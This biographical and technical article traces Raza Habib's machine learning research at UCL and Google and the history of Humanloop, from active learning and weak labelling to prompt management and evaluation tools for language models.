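# Raza Habib: from machine learning research at UCL to Humanloop and Anthropic

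## Education and research at UCL and Google

Raza Habib is a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur who works at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. He studied physics at Cambridge, earned a master's degree and a doctorate at University College London (UCL), and interned at Google, where he worked on speech synthesis. In 2020 he co-founded Humanloop, a London company that began with tools for labelling data and later sold tools for building on language models. He and much of the Humanloop team joined Anthropic in August 2025, according to AI Engineer's conference speaker biography, *Raza Habib*.

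Habib's early research involves labelled data, which are examples that a person has marked with the right answer, such as a photograph marked "cat" or a recording of a sentence marked "angry". A model trained on enough of them can label new examples. Labels are expensive because a person has to check each example, and labelling contracts or medical scans requires an expert.

A latent variable model is a probabilistic model that explains observed data using hidden quantities that have to be inferred. In a recording of a spoken sentence, for example, the words account for much of the sound, and the speaker's mood and tempo account for much of the rest, but the mood is usually not labelled. The model combines a distribution p(z) over the hidden quantities z with a distribution p(x|z) over recordings x given those quantities. Summing over every possible z gives the probability of the recording: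 p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. When p(x|z) contains a neural network, this integral cannot be solved exactly in practice. Researchers therefore train a second network to guess z from x, and adjust both networks to raise a lower bound on log p(x). All of the papers below use this method, which is called variational inference.

### From physics to machine learning

Habib read natural sciences at Cambridge and specialised in physics. He told the podcast of the data company Alation that he looked into finance as an undergraduate but it seemed zero-sum to him, and after graduating he joined a small startup instead. Stackforce, a site that aggregates professional profiles, lists him at Cambridge from 2010 to 2014 and then in business development at JustPark, a parking company, until December 2015.

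Habib read *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, a textbook by the physicist David MacKay, on the Tube to that job. He recognised the mathematics he had learned in physics, applied to how a computer can learn. He planned to take a master's degree in machine learning and then start a company. He took the master's, in machine learning and computational statistics, at UCL, but postponed the company to do a doctorate, which took four or five years.

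David Barber, the head of UCL's AI centre, supervised Habib's doctorate, which began in 2017. A July 2022 announcement by the investor Index Ventures, *Humanloop launches a suite of tools to help humans ‘teach’ AI algorithms*, also lists the UCL professor Emine Yilmaz as a supervisor. The subject was probabilistic deep learning, which applies ideas from Bayesian statistics to neural networks. Such a network returns probabilities over the possible answers instead of a single answer, so its user can see where its predictions are uncertain.

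That had a practical use almost immediately. A close friend, Richard Ahlfeld, was starting Monolith AI, a company that applied machine learning to physical engineering, and asked Habib to help out briefly. In Latent Space's *Building the Foundation Model Ops Platform*, a 2023 podcast interview, Habib recalled that he ended up helping at least one day a week. Monolith's first customer was McLaren. Its engineers would put a car in a wind tunnel, change the ride height at each of the four corners and measure everything, which took a whole day and produced a lot of overlapping information. Monolith's system used the latest results to recommend the tests from which the engineers would learn most.

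The technique is active learning, in which the model selects the examples whose labels would improve it most and a person labels them. In the wind tunnel, each label is a measurement that takes tunnel time. Monolith also trained neural networks as faster substitutes for slow airflow simulations. Habib describes himself as the company's founding engineer, while the Stackforce profile lists him as a "data scientist" from January 2018 to January 2020. The titles are compatible in a company that small, and both refer to a part-time post.

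The end of Habib's doctorate is harder to date. When he left research for Humanloop in 2020, he had enough results for a thesis but had not written one. UCL eventually warned him that he had about two months left to submit. He told Latent Space that he almost gave up on it but finished because his grandfather had badly wanted to see him do so and because the title would make it easier to teach at a university one day.

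Stackforce says Habib's doctorate ended in June 2022, but Index Ventures described it on 28 July of that year as still "in the final stages". A thesis submitted around June and examined some months later would fit both accounts, and Habib agreed when an interviewer dated the award to 2022. *Building Europe's most exciting AI company with Raza Habib, CEO Humanloop*, a page by the investor AlbionVC, says Humanloop was founded after the doctorate. Most of the research was done by then, but he did not yet have the degree. The thesis is missing from *Raza Habib*, the list of his publications in the computer science bibliography dblp, so his papers are the better guide to what he worked on. The three most important date from 2018 to 2020 and compare their methods with others from those years.

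### Sampling through a smaller space

Habib's first conference paper, a poster at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019, addresses an old problem in Bayesian statistics, how to draw random samples from a complicated probability distribution. For example, someone fitting a model of heart disease wants many plausible settings of its coefficients, sampled in proportion to their probability given the data.

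Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) gets such samples by taking random steps. From the current point, the sampler proposes another, compares their probabilities, and either moves or stays. It eventually visits each region in proportion to its probability, but this can take a very long time. In a space of many dimensions, the probable points often lie close to a thin curved surface, and nearly every random step leaves it. Variational inference is much quicker because it fits a simpler distribution to the complicated one, but running it longer can't correct the errors caused by what the simpler distribution is unable to express.

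Habib and Barber (2019), in *Auxiliary Variational MCMC*, put the two together. They first fit a latent variable model to the target distribution p(x). One neural network maps a point x down to a hidden variable a with few dimensions, through a distribution p(a|x); another maps a back up, through q(x|a). Sampling then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a from p(a|x), which takes the current point x down into the small space.
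2. Add Gaussian noise to a, which gives a new point a′ nearby.
3. Draw a candidate x′ from q(x′|a′), which takes a′ back up into the full space.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, R), where R = p(x′) p(a′|x′) q(x|a) / ( p(x) p(a|x) q(x′|a′) ). Otherwise stay at x.

A short step in the small space can be a long one in the full space, and the candidate tends to land on the probable surface because the upward map has learned where that surface lies. Habib and Barber found that without step 2, the two maps nearly undo each other, so the candidate lands almost where it started.

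The ratio R compares the move from x to x′ with the return move, and this correction ensures that the chain preserves p(x) even if the fitted model is rough. The guarantee applies to the long run. If the fit has missed a region of high probability altogether, the sampler is unlikely to go there in any reasonable time, as the paper acknowledges.

Their clearest demonstration uses two Gaussian bumps in the plane, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 20 apart. A random walk that starts in one bump has to cross a wide region of near-zero probability to reach the other, and in 20,000 samples it never did. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method that uses the slope of the distribution to make longer moves, also got trapped. The new sampler, with a one-dimensional hidden variable, jumped between the bumps in single steps.

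On efficiency the results are mixed. Successive MCMC samples resemble one another, so statisticians count the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be worth as much. The comparison included two other samplers that use neural networks, A-NICE-MC and L2HMC. Training on the two bumps took Habib and Barber's sampler 2 seconds, against 1,289 for A-NICE-MC and 2,619 for L2HMC. With training time counted, it yielded about 300 times as many effective samples per second as A-NICE-MC on that problem and about four times as many on a ring-shaped distribution, and it beat both rivals on every test. With training time left out, the picture changes a good deal:

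| Effective samples per second, sampling time only | Auxiliary sampler | A-NICE-MC | L2HMC | Hamiltonian | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 35 | 807 | 6 | 625 | 688 |
| Two Gaussians | 66 | 288 | 3 | trapped | trapped |
| Two heavy-tailed bumps | 74 | 45 | no result | 1 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 48 | 2,660 | 87 | 180 | 1,858 |

The most realistic case is the logistic regression, a model with 14 unknowns fitted to 270 records from a heart disease data set. The plain random walk was almost forty times as fast as their method there, probably because a random-walk step needs no neural network. The method was therefore useful where simple samplers fail because of separate peaks or heavy tails, but there was little reason to prefer it on easier targets. Habib and Barber expected its disadvantage against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to shrink with larger data sets, but did not test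 that.

They also advertised the sampler as needing no gradients of the target distribution. This is true of the four steps above, but the fitting beforehand uses the gradient of log p(x) unless it is done with an alternative estimator.

### Measuring the distance between distributions that do not overlap

Fitting one distribution to another requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average under p of log( p(x)/q(x) ). It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they become more different. But if p puts probability where q has none, the ratio divides by zero and the divergence has no finite value.

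*Spread Divergence* (2018) proposed a remedy. Zhang, Habib and Barber were among its authors. Peter Hayes was a fellow doctoral student who later co-founded Humanloop with Habib. dblp lists Hayes as an author of the version at the 2020 ICML conference, but not of the 2018 version.

In their example, p puts all its probability on the point 0 and q puts all its probability on the point 1. The KL divergence between them is undefined, and it stays undefined if q moves to 0.5 or to 0.001. It is defined only when the points coincide, where it equals zero. The divergence therefore gives a training algorithm no information about which direction to move q to bring it closer to p.

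Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to both points turns each into a bell curve. The curves overlap everywhere, and the KL divergence between them is (μp − μq)² / (2σ²), where μp and μq are the positions of the two points. With a variance of 0.5, the divergence equals the squared distance between the points, so it is 1 at a distance of 1, 0.25 at a distance of 0.5, and falls smoothly to zero where the points meet.

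The problem is common in latent variable models. If a network turns two hidden numbers into a point in three-dimensional space and adds no noise to the output, every point it can produce lies on a surface. A real data point slightly off that surface has a likelihood of zero, so training by maximum likelihood cannot start. Adding noise to both the data and the model's output solves this problem.

Zhang and colleagues proved that blurring two different distributions with the same Gaussian noise never makes them identical. Adding the noise multiplies each distribution's Fourier transform by a function that is never zero, so dividing by that function recovers the original. In practice, too much noise can still make the distributions so alike that a computer struggles to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore learned the shape of the noise during training, choosing the one that keeps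 the two distributions as distinguishable as possible.

*Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Habib also co-wrote, used the idea to train image generators with measures other than the usual KL divergence. Reversing the order of p and q, for instance, gave sharper images of handwritten digits.

*A Discrete-Time Variational Objective for Degenerate Diffusion and Equivalence to Flow Matching* (Dolga, Dahake and Barber, 2026) later applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Generators that take each step without randomness tend to give better samples in fewer steps. But then the step a generator takes and the step it should take are both single points, so the KL divergence between them is undefined, as in the two-point example.

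Dolga and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both points, which made the training objective a weighted squared distance between them. For one choice of noise and schedule, this matches the objective used in flow matching, a newer family of generators that researchers normally justify with continuous-time equations. Dolga and colleagues also proved that an ideally trained generator of this kind recovers the distribution of its finite training set as the number of steps goes to infinity. Habib did not work on this paper, but it depends on the measure he helped devise.

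### Controlling a synthetic voice with half an hour of labels

Habib's internship at Google produced the paper closest to his later business. A footnote in the paper describes work done while interning at Google AI, which then included the Google Brain team, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great AI Implementation with Raza Habib of Humanloop* introduced him as a former research intern. The internship seems more likely to have lasted about six months than a full year, though accounts differ. Index Ventures wrote of a year at Google Brain in California, and Habib himself has spoken of a "year long internship" and, elsewhere, of almost a year. Stackforce's aggregated profile gives May to November 2019. Such a profile is weak evidence, but it is the only account that gives months, and the paper came out within that period, in October 2019.

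The research question was how to make a synthetic voice sound happy or slow on request. By 2019, neural text-to-speech systems read sentences aloud very well. Adding latent variables let them learn differences in style without labels, but each training run might give the variables different meanings, and someone then had to listen to the output to find out what each one controlled.

Habib, Mariooryad and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis*, added two sets of hidden variables to Tacotron, Google's speech system. The first set represents the attribute to be controlled, and they fixed its meaning in advance by labelling a small share of the recordings. The second set has no labels and captures the remaining variation in rhythm and intonation. Training uses the known value of the attribute when a recording is labelled. For an unlabelled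 recording, it tries every possible value, such as each of six emotional states, and averages the results, weighting each by the model's current estimate of that value's probability.

Their data set held 72,405 short utterances by 40 English speakers, 52 hours in all. Voice actors had read the lines in a happy, sad or angry voice, each at two levels of intensity. When only 1% of the data, about 30 minutes of speech, had emotion labels, a separate classifier could still recognise the requested emotion in the synthetic speech far more often than chance, though less reliably than with more labels. Speaking rate remained controllable with only 15 minutes of labelled speech. The speaking-rate result is mainly a proof of principle since, as they pointed out, a program can easily count syllables per second for the whole data set.

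Without intervention, the part of the model that predicts emotion soon assigned every recording to the same category and never recovered. The team added a term that rewarded correct predictions on the labelled recordings, and emotion control was best when those recordings also counted a hundred times as much as the others. The team acknowledged that their theory does not strictly require either measure.

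Listeners rated the naturalness of speech from 1 to 5. Ordinary Tacotron scored 4.088 and human speech 4.521. The version with control over speaking rate scored 4.158, and the one with control over pitch variation 4.276. Tacotron with only the unlabelled hidden variables scored 4.244, so most of the gain over the baseline probably came from those variables and not from the labels. These ratings are for models with labels on 10% of the data. Habib and colleagues wrote that quality held up at 1% too, but their evidence was a computed measure of similarity to real recordings, on which the speaking-rate model did worse than the baseline. They reasonably considered this measure misleading for changes of timing, but they had no listening test to support the claim about quality at 1%.

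In a short passage on ethics, the paper also warns that more controllable speech could help people commit fraud or spread misinformation, and that needing less data increases this risk. It concludes that the benefits for human-computer interfaces likely outweigh the risks, and urges other researchers to take misuse seriously.

Habib liked Google but did not want to stay. He told Latent Space that his colleagues were very capable but the place was comfortable, and that he wanted a small team where the work felt existential. After returning from California, he started trying out side projects with Hayes and Jordan Burgess, an acquaintance from Cambridge. One of these projects became Humanloop.

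## Humanloop's first business: training AI with fewer labels

Humanloop grew out of slow projects that its founders had seen in industry. In a November 2020 podcast interview (Software Engineering Daily, *SED 1161 Transcript*), Habib recalled a team that took almost two years to deploy a fairly simple system for sorting text into categories. The team's subject experts labelled the data, while an outside data science team trained the models and had to explain to the experts how to label. The two groups repeatedly discussed the instructions, relabelled the data and retrained the models. Habib thought better tools could turn this into one continuous process.

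### The founders and the early money

Habib became chief executive and built the machine learning behind the product. Hayes, also still a doctoral student, had already co-founded Certua, a finance platform. He became chief technology officer and kept the large models running as more customers used them. Burgess, the chief product officer, designed the interface. He had worked at Amazon and at Bloomsbury AI, a company formed to commercialise UCL research, whose team joined Facebook in 2018. All the founders talked to customers and sold the product.

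Habib's supervisors, Barber and Yilmaz, were the academic co-founders and advised on the research. Barber also became chief research officer. Humanloop's team page listed Yilmaz, who had worked on Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana, as a machine learning consultant.

Humanloop's first investment came from the UCL Technology Fund, which AlbionVC manages with the university's commercialisation company, UCL Business (UCLB). Habib told AlbionVC that he had gone to its office for coffee with "a million and one different ideas". UCLB's *Humanloop raises funding to teach AI to learn from humans faster* (2020) announced the investment on 29 July 2020 without giving the amount. The same day, the founders, who were in the summer 2020 batch of the Californian startup accelerator Y Combinator, presented the product on the technology forum Hacker News.

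Index Ventures then led a $2.6 million seed round. Y Combinator, LocalGlobe and Albion also took part, according to Tech.eu's *Index Ventures backs Humanloop with $2.6 million to help humans teach AI*. Index announced the round in July 2022, and UKTN's *Humanloop raises £2m to ‘democratise’ access to AI* reported that the money had gone towards hiring engineers.

Habib praised UCL's treatment of founders when speaking to AlbionVC, an investor that manages the university's fund. He said that, as far as he knew, UCL takes no stake in a student's company and makes no claim to the student's intellectual property. He called its stakes in companies founded by academics "very reasonable", at least in computer science. Humanloop's founders included both students and academics, but he did not say what stake, if any, UCL took in the company.

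### Asking an expert about the right examples

Humanloop's first product was a website where a team could label text and train a model at the same time. A company might use it to sort customer support tickets by topic. Software Engineering Daily's interview describes the active learning loop in some detail:

1. The company uploads its tickets, and its support staff label a small first batch.
2. Humanloop trains a model on that batch and shows the staff how accurate it is so far.
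3. The model scores every unlabelled ticket by how much its label would help. If the model already recognises returns but has seen few late deliveries, tickets about late deliveries move up the queue.
4. The staff label the tickets at the top of the queue, the model updates, and the loop repeats until the accuracy is good enough.

The trained model then sorts new tickets. It can handle those with high-confidence predictions automatically and send the rest to a person, whose answers become further training data.

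The third step is the difficult one. A simple approach picks the text whose prediction has the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when the model considers all the categories equally likely. But as the founders explained in Humanloop's *Launch HN* (2020), this often selects text that is ambiguous even to people. Suppose a model gives a tweet a 50% chance of being positive. A label would teach the model a lot if it has never seen a similar tweet, but very little if the tweet is truly unclear.

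Humanloop used Bayesian deep learning to tell these cases apart. Ordinary training finds one best setting of a network's parameters, whereas the Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over many plausible settings. If every plausible setting gives the tweet a 50% chance, the tweet is probably ambiguous. If half of them give it 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half to trust.

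Doing this exactly is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, so Humanloop used approximations. Retraining was also slow, and labelers would not want to wait overnight between batches. Humanloop therefore updated a subset of the parameters quickly after each batch and ran the full retraining in the background.

### Ten times fewer labels?

UCLB, which helps manage the fund that had just invested in Humanloop, wrote that the company's systems improved with "10 times less human training than existing systems". The founders also promised "5-10x less labelled data" in their launch text, and the company later advertised "10x fewer annotations needed" on its home page. Habib was more careful in *Why you should be using active learning to build ML*, where he wrote that a tenfold reduction was possible "in some cases".

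The published test closest to these claims found a much smaller saving. In *Measuring Active Learning performance in the real world*, Habib reported a trial with Black Swan Data, a company that analyses online conversations for consumer brands. Black Swan supplied randomly selected social media posts that its team had already labelled. Humanloop trained thousands of models on subsets of increasing size, choosing the posts at random or by active learning, and compared the models' F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of relevant items that the model finds.

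In one of the three data sets, the models trained on randomly chosen posts levelled off at about 87%. With active learning, the model reached that score after 600 labels. Habib said active learning reduced the number of labels needed by about 40%, though the post says both "at least" and "as much as" 40%. A 40% reduction means needing 60 labels instead of 100, which is fewer by a factor of about 1.7.

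The test may understate what the method can do, because the software could choose only from posts that Black Swan had already labelled. But Humanloop was testing its own product, and it counted labels rather than working time. Posts that are hard for a model may also take people longer to label. Even so, the 40% figure is much better supported than the tenfold one.

Customers found uses that the founders had not planned. In *Four lessons from a year building tools for machine learning*, Habib described two lawyers who, without a data scientist, trained a model in a few hours to extract the outcomes of 80,000 legal judgments. He did not report the model's accuracy. Other teams labelled a handful of examples to see whether a project was feasible, and dropped it if the early accuracy looked poor.

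### Writing rules instead of labels

Active learning can't start until someone has labelled a first batch, and an expert may have only a few hours to spare. Humanloop's second product, Programmatic, used programmatic labelling, in which the expert writes rules and software applies them to the whole data set. Burgess claimed in *Introducing Humanloop Programmatic* that a data scientist could label millions of examples in the time it takes to label hundreds by hand. The software ran on the customer's own computer, which kept the data private. Early users were posting about it by March 2022, and UKTN reported in July that more than 30 companies used it.

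Habib, in *Why I changed my mind about weak labeling for ML*, wrote that the idea had made no sense to him at first. If the rules are good, why train a model at all, and if they are bad, why would a model trained on their output be any better? (He had come round to some extent by November 2020, when he called it "a great technique" for starting without labels.)

His example is a program that separates clickbait from real news. One rule might label any headline that starts with a number as clickbait and leave all others unlabeled. Applying five such rules to 10,000 headlines gives a table with a row for each headline and a column for each rule, with many gaps and conflicting labels. The simplest way to combine the labels is a majority vote in each row, but this gives a poor rule as much influence as a good one.

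A better method estimates how accurate each rule is. Suppose one rule is right 90% of the time and votes "clickbait", while two rules that are each right 60% of the time vote "news". If their errors are independent and both kinds of headline are equally common, the odds of clickbait are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the headline is probably clickbait even though the majority voted for news.

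The software can estimate these accuracies without knowing the right answers, because a rule that usually agrees with the others is probably accurate. The estimates can be wrong if several rules are nearly identical, since those rules will agree with each other even when they are all mistaken.

The last step is to train an ordinary model on the combined labels. The model can outperform the rules because it takes the whole headline as input and may learn patterns that no rule covers. This answers Habib's original objection, provided that the rules are reasonably good.

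*Integrated Weak Learning* (Hayes, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined the last two steps. The five founders wrote the paper with Mingtian Zhang, who had also worked on the spread divergence. Their method trains the final model and the model of the rules' accuracy together, so that each can correct the other. It can also give a rule more weight on some examples than on others. They extended a proof from the spread divergence work by treating a rule's mistakes as noise added to the true label. The true label probabilities can be recovered if the error rates are known and the noise does not make categories indistinguishable. In practice the error rates are unknown, but a few labels made by hand help to estimate them.

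With 1% of the training data labelled by hand, the method beat the other ways of combining rules by 2 to 5 F1 points on five of six data sets. Hayes and colleagues also trained the same model on the hand labels alone, which shows how much the rules added:

| F1 score | 1% labelled, no rules | 1% labelled, with rules | 10% labelled, no rules | 10% labelled, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 87.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
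| Census (income) | 80.4 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| SMS (spam) | 96.8 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| TREC (types of question) | 51.8 | 67.3 | 72.5 | 71.2 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 91.3 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

The rules helped a lot on TREC, where 1% of the data is only about 50 labels. At 10%, they made little difference on any dataset. This fits Habib's view that rules are best for getting started and that active learning is more useful later. But labeling 10% of the data can still be a lot of work, since on AG News it means 9,600 labels.

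### Measuring a model with few labels

A customer also needs labels to test how well the finished model works. The examples active learning selects are unsuitable for this because they are deliberately unrepresentative. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021), a paper by all five founders, therefore examines which examples to label for a test.

Suppose a model is used to detect offensive comments, and 5% of 10,000 comments are offensive. A uniform random sample of 200 will contain about 10 offensive ones. If the model detects 8 of those 10, its recall appears to be 80%, but with so few cases the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points either way. Labelling more of the comments that are likely to be offensive would narrow that margin, but the sample would no longer represent the whole set.

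Poisson sampling corrects for this with weights. The software selects each comment n independently, with its own probability bₙ, and gives each selected comment a weight of 1/bₙ. A comment with a 50% chance of selection therefore counts twice, and one with a 1% chance counts a hundred times. To estimate recall, the software adds up the weights of the offensive comments that the model caught and divides by the total weight of all the offensive comments in the sample. Both sums are correct on average, and the small bias in their ratio shrinks as the test set grows.

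The best probabilities are proportional to how far each comment's label is likely to move the final score, up to a maximum of 1. That depends on the unknown labels, so Yilmaz and colleagues estimated it from the model's predictions. Because models can be overconfident, they moved each prediction slightly toward 50%, replacing the predicted probability p with 0.9p + 0.05. A comment that the model considers certainly harmless is then treated as having a 5% chance of being offensive.

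Importance sampling, the better-known alternative, also favours informative comments and weights them. But it puts each comment back after drawing it, so it can draw the same comment twice, which adds no new information. It also can't guarantee that a crucial comment will be included, whereas Poisson sampling can, by setting that comment's probability to 1. Setting every probability to 1 means labelling the whole set, which gives the exact score.

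Yilmaz and colleagues proved that when the number of draws, M, is small compared with the number of comments, N, the expected squared error of Poisson sampling is at most (1 − M/N) times that of importance sampling. For 200 draws from 10,000 comments, this guarantees only a 2% reduction. The gap widens as M grows, especially once some comments' probabilities of being selected reach 1. With 200 labels, this happens only if a comment matters at least 50 times as much as the average one.

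The experiments agreed with the theory. In one, a network had to recognise the digit 8 among 11,200 test images. Over 3,000 runs, Poisson sampling gave smaller errors than importance sampling and uniform sampling as the number of labels increased. But no image had a selection probability of 1 until about a quarter of the set was labelled. Poisson sampling also did better on average with a collection of newsgroup posts.

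The advantage at small sample sizes was clearest on a set of 600 online comments with six possible kinds of toxicity, where only 125 of the 3,600 possible labels were positive. A customer who can afford 200 labels out of 10,000 probably gets most of the benefit from choosing informative comments at all, which both methods do. Humanloop advertised that its labelling tool built test sets automatically, but did not say whether it used this method.

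### Was labelled data the main obstacle?

Both products were based on the assumption that a shortage of labelled data was holding AI back. When Index Ventures announced its investment in July 2022, Habib said that people would be shocked by what language AI could already do, and that the biggest challenge was getting data into a form the AI could use. Erin Price-Wright, a partner at Index, argued that good algorithms were increasingly available ready-made but properly labelled data was missing, a view in which she and Habib both had a commercial interest.

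There was good evidence for part of Humanloop's case. Expert labels were expensive, and Habib had found that standard models worked surprisingly well without much adjustment. But the amount of labelling needed varied widely. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, using all the labels instead of 1% raised the score from 52 to 82 on TREC, but only from 87 to 91 on AG News. They thought the pretrained language model that supplied the text features probably explained some of the strong results with few labels.

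In *Four lessons*, Habib wrote that, in his experience, projects also often failed because their goals were unclear or because a finished model never reached production. Teams tended to discover, once they started labelling, that they had chosen the wrong categories. Using fewer labels would not solve these problems, but a faster loop would reveal them sooner.

The founders had considered whether better language models would remove the need for labels. In their 2020 launch text, they mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, but maintained that good labelled data was still one of the biggest bottlenecks. Habib told Software Engineering Daily that GPT-3 was exciting but had only "a facsimile of understanding", and that getting good results from it took a lot of effort. Later models took much less effort, and Humanloop changed its product to suit them.

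## Humanloop's turn to tools for language models

A language model learns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to a prompt, which contains instructions and context. A week after OpenAI first let customers fine-tune GPT-3, or train it further on examples of their own task, Habib reviewed the model for people building products. In *How good is GPT-3 in practice?*, he concluded that it was almost never the best choice unless the task was to generate text. To sort text into categories, a company could label a few hundred examples and fine-tune BERT, a much smaller model from Google. Habib was impressed that GPT-3 could attempt the same task with only a handful of labelled examples in its prompt, but he found it hard to predict how the choice of examples would affect the results.

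He expected this to change. He extrapolated from OpenAI's published results and guessed that a model 100 times larger might perform as well with a few examples as a fine-tuned model does with many. The change that mattered to Humanloop came sooner and had little to do with model size.

In early 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained to follow written instructions. People first wrote instructions with good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on those pairs. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same instruction. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI used it to train the first model to give answers likely to rank highly. As Habib pointed out in Y Combinator's *The REAL Potential of Generative AI* (2023), people preferred answers from a version about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3 to those from GPT-3. At an event hosted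 by the investor Bain Capital Ventures, he argued that the model already had many of the abilities and that the training made them easy to use.

Language models undercut Humanloop's labelling business. A support team that once labelled hundreds of tickets could now describe each category in a sentence and let the model sort them. Habib told Alation he saw that data would no longer need annotating if models kept improving at that rate. He was right about training data, but companies still needed people to check the models' results, and support for this checking became a large part of Humanloop's new product.

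### Ten customers in two days

The founders had paying customers and reasonable growth, so Habib found the decision frightening. To size the new market, he filled in Y Combinator's application form. He estimated that 300 or 400 companies in the world might need tools for building on language models, and the founders were betting that this market would grow. He told Latent Space that conversations with OpenAI about how many companies used its models supported the estimate.

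They gave themselves two weeks to find ten paying customers. They contacted companies that were already building on GPT-3, showed them designs, and had ten by the second day. Habib has told the story to both Latent Space and Alation, but he explained what the customers bought only to Latent Space. They paid to be design partners, helping to shape a tool that Humanloop had yet to build. Habib did not give the price. Many of the companies were already managing prompts with a mix of spreadsheets, analytics software and OpenAI's own test page. Ten quick sales are good evidence that these companies shared a problem, but weaker evidence that they would keep paying for Humanloop's solution.

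He puts the experiment about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That is within weeks of Index Ventures' announcement on 28 July, in which he still called data the biggest challenge. Funding announcements often come long after the deal, so the pitch may have been out of date when it was published.

Humanloop kept some of its labelling business at first. In *How to Improve GPT‑3 with Human Feedback*, Burgess offered a closed test of a tool in which experts marked and corrected GPT-3's answers, and developers used the results to fine-tune the model. One of his headings was "Prompt engineering is not all you need". Habib's *Announcing: Humanloop for Large Language Models* then opened a broader product to all developers, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The product recorded users' feedback on a model's answers, compared prompts, and fine-tuned models with one click.

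The buyers also changed, from machine learning engineers, who had often wanted to build their own tools, to product engineers, who cared mainly about the result and were happy to pay. After ChatGPT's release, demand overwhelmed the team, which had stayed at four people for almost two years. Habib recalled that from about November to March they were "barely functioning".

### An email assistant, from first prompt to release

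Suppose a furniture shop was building an assistant to draft replies to customers' emails. Its prompt would be a template asking for a short, polite reply, with gaps for the customer's email, the order record and the relevant shop policy. Humanloop would save the template, the choice of model and the model's settings as version 1. The shop could try that version on ten or twenty past emails at once in Humanloop's editor.

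Once the assistant was live, it fetched the current version from Humanloop for each email, filled the gaps and sent the prompt to the model. Humanloop logged the email, the draft and the version under a unique ID, and the assistant then added the staff's reaction to the same record. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Habib sorted these reactions into three types:

- **Votes** are explicit ratings such as a thumbs up. Few people give them, and those who do tend to have extreme opinions.
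- **Actions** show whether someone sent the draft, copied it or asked for another.
- **Corrections** are the edits someone made before sending it, which also provide an example of a better answer.

Suppose the staff keep regenerating drafts about returns. A product manager filters the log for those drafts, opens one in the editor and sees that the returns policy is missing from the prompt. She pastes it in and runs the model again. If the draft is now correct, the problem is the search that selects documents for the prompt. If it is still wrong, she needs to change the instructions or try another model.

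She fixes the search, rewrites a sentence and saves version 2. Before releasing it, she runs both versions on 200 past emails and scores the drafts. This is called an evaluation, or eval. Ordinary code checks that each draft has the right order number, a second language model rates the tone, and support staff mark a sample as pass or fail. Because a model can answer the same email differently each time, she runs the eval several times and averages the scores.

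Every time she adjusts the prompt to score better on those 200 emails, the score becomes a less reliable guide to how it will handle new ones. Habib therefore advised keeping a separate test set that nobody looks at during development. If the final scores are above the shop's thresholds, version 2 can go live, and the same checks can run automatically on every later change.

The shop could also compare the versions on real emails. Humanloop's first release did this with a multi-armed bandit, a method that sends more traffic to whichever version is doing better. One common form, Thompson sampling, chooses each version with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. If staff have sent 60 of 100 drafts from version 1 and 70 of 100 from version 2, the probability that version 2 is better is about 93%, assuming every acceptance rate was equally plausible at the start. About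 93% of the next emails would then go to version 2, and the rest would go to version 1 to keep testing it.

The first release of Humanloop's tools for language models measured an application's performance mainly after it had gone live. In September 2023, Humanloop was still privately testing tools for evaluating applications before launch. It opened the full evaluation system to all companies with its general release in November 2024.

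### Evals and product metrics

In MLOps Community's *Product Metrics are LLM Evals* (2025), Habib argued that the best evals are the same as product metrics. Two salespeople may want different summaries of the same call, so there is no single right answer to test against. A summary succeeds if it helps the person who asked for it. A company can't measure that before release, so it uses evals as a substitute.

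Users don't always notice mistakes. A busy employee at the furniture shop may send a draft that promises a refund the policy does not allow, and the log will record it as a success. This matters in one of Habib's own examples, Filevine, which makes software for lawyers. Its system for extracting information from documents was just over 50% accurate, and the company raised this to more than 90% by testing each change. Accuracy here means agreement with the correct answer, which may not be clear from a lawyer's clicks.

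His claim therefore works well for drafts and summaries, but less well where an answer can be wrong without the user knowing. In practice, according to AI Engineer's biography of him, Habib supplemented user feedback with automated checks and expert review, especially for sensitive or regulated work.

Expert review is expensive, so Humanloop's customers often used it to build a cheaper automated judge. Lawyers would mark outputs as pass or fail and explain why, and the team would turn their reasons into a prompt for a language model that could score thousands more. Habib required the model's verdicts to correlate highly with the experts'. Simple agreement would be a poor check, because if experts pass 90% of drafts, a model that passes every draft agrees with them 90% of the time without catching any bad ones.

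### Lawyers and linguists as prompt writers

Habib also held that the people who know the subject should write the prompts. Lawyers at Filevine spent hours in Humanloop's editor, and linguists at the language-learning company Duolingo refined the prompts for its lessons. Engineers often can't tell what a good answer looks like in someone else's field. If the prompts are in the code, a product manager who wants to change one sentence may have to file a request and wait for an engineer to redeploy the application.

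But a prompt controls a live product much as code does, and most lawyers have never tested software. Adding a sentence to improve answers about one kind of contract can make answers about another kind worse. Habib's solution was to give experts the protections programmers already have, such as a history of every change and tests before release. He also recommended including someone on the team with a background in statistics or machine learning, who would know to keep test data separate and repeat the runs.

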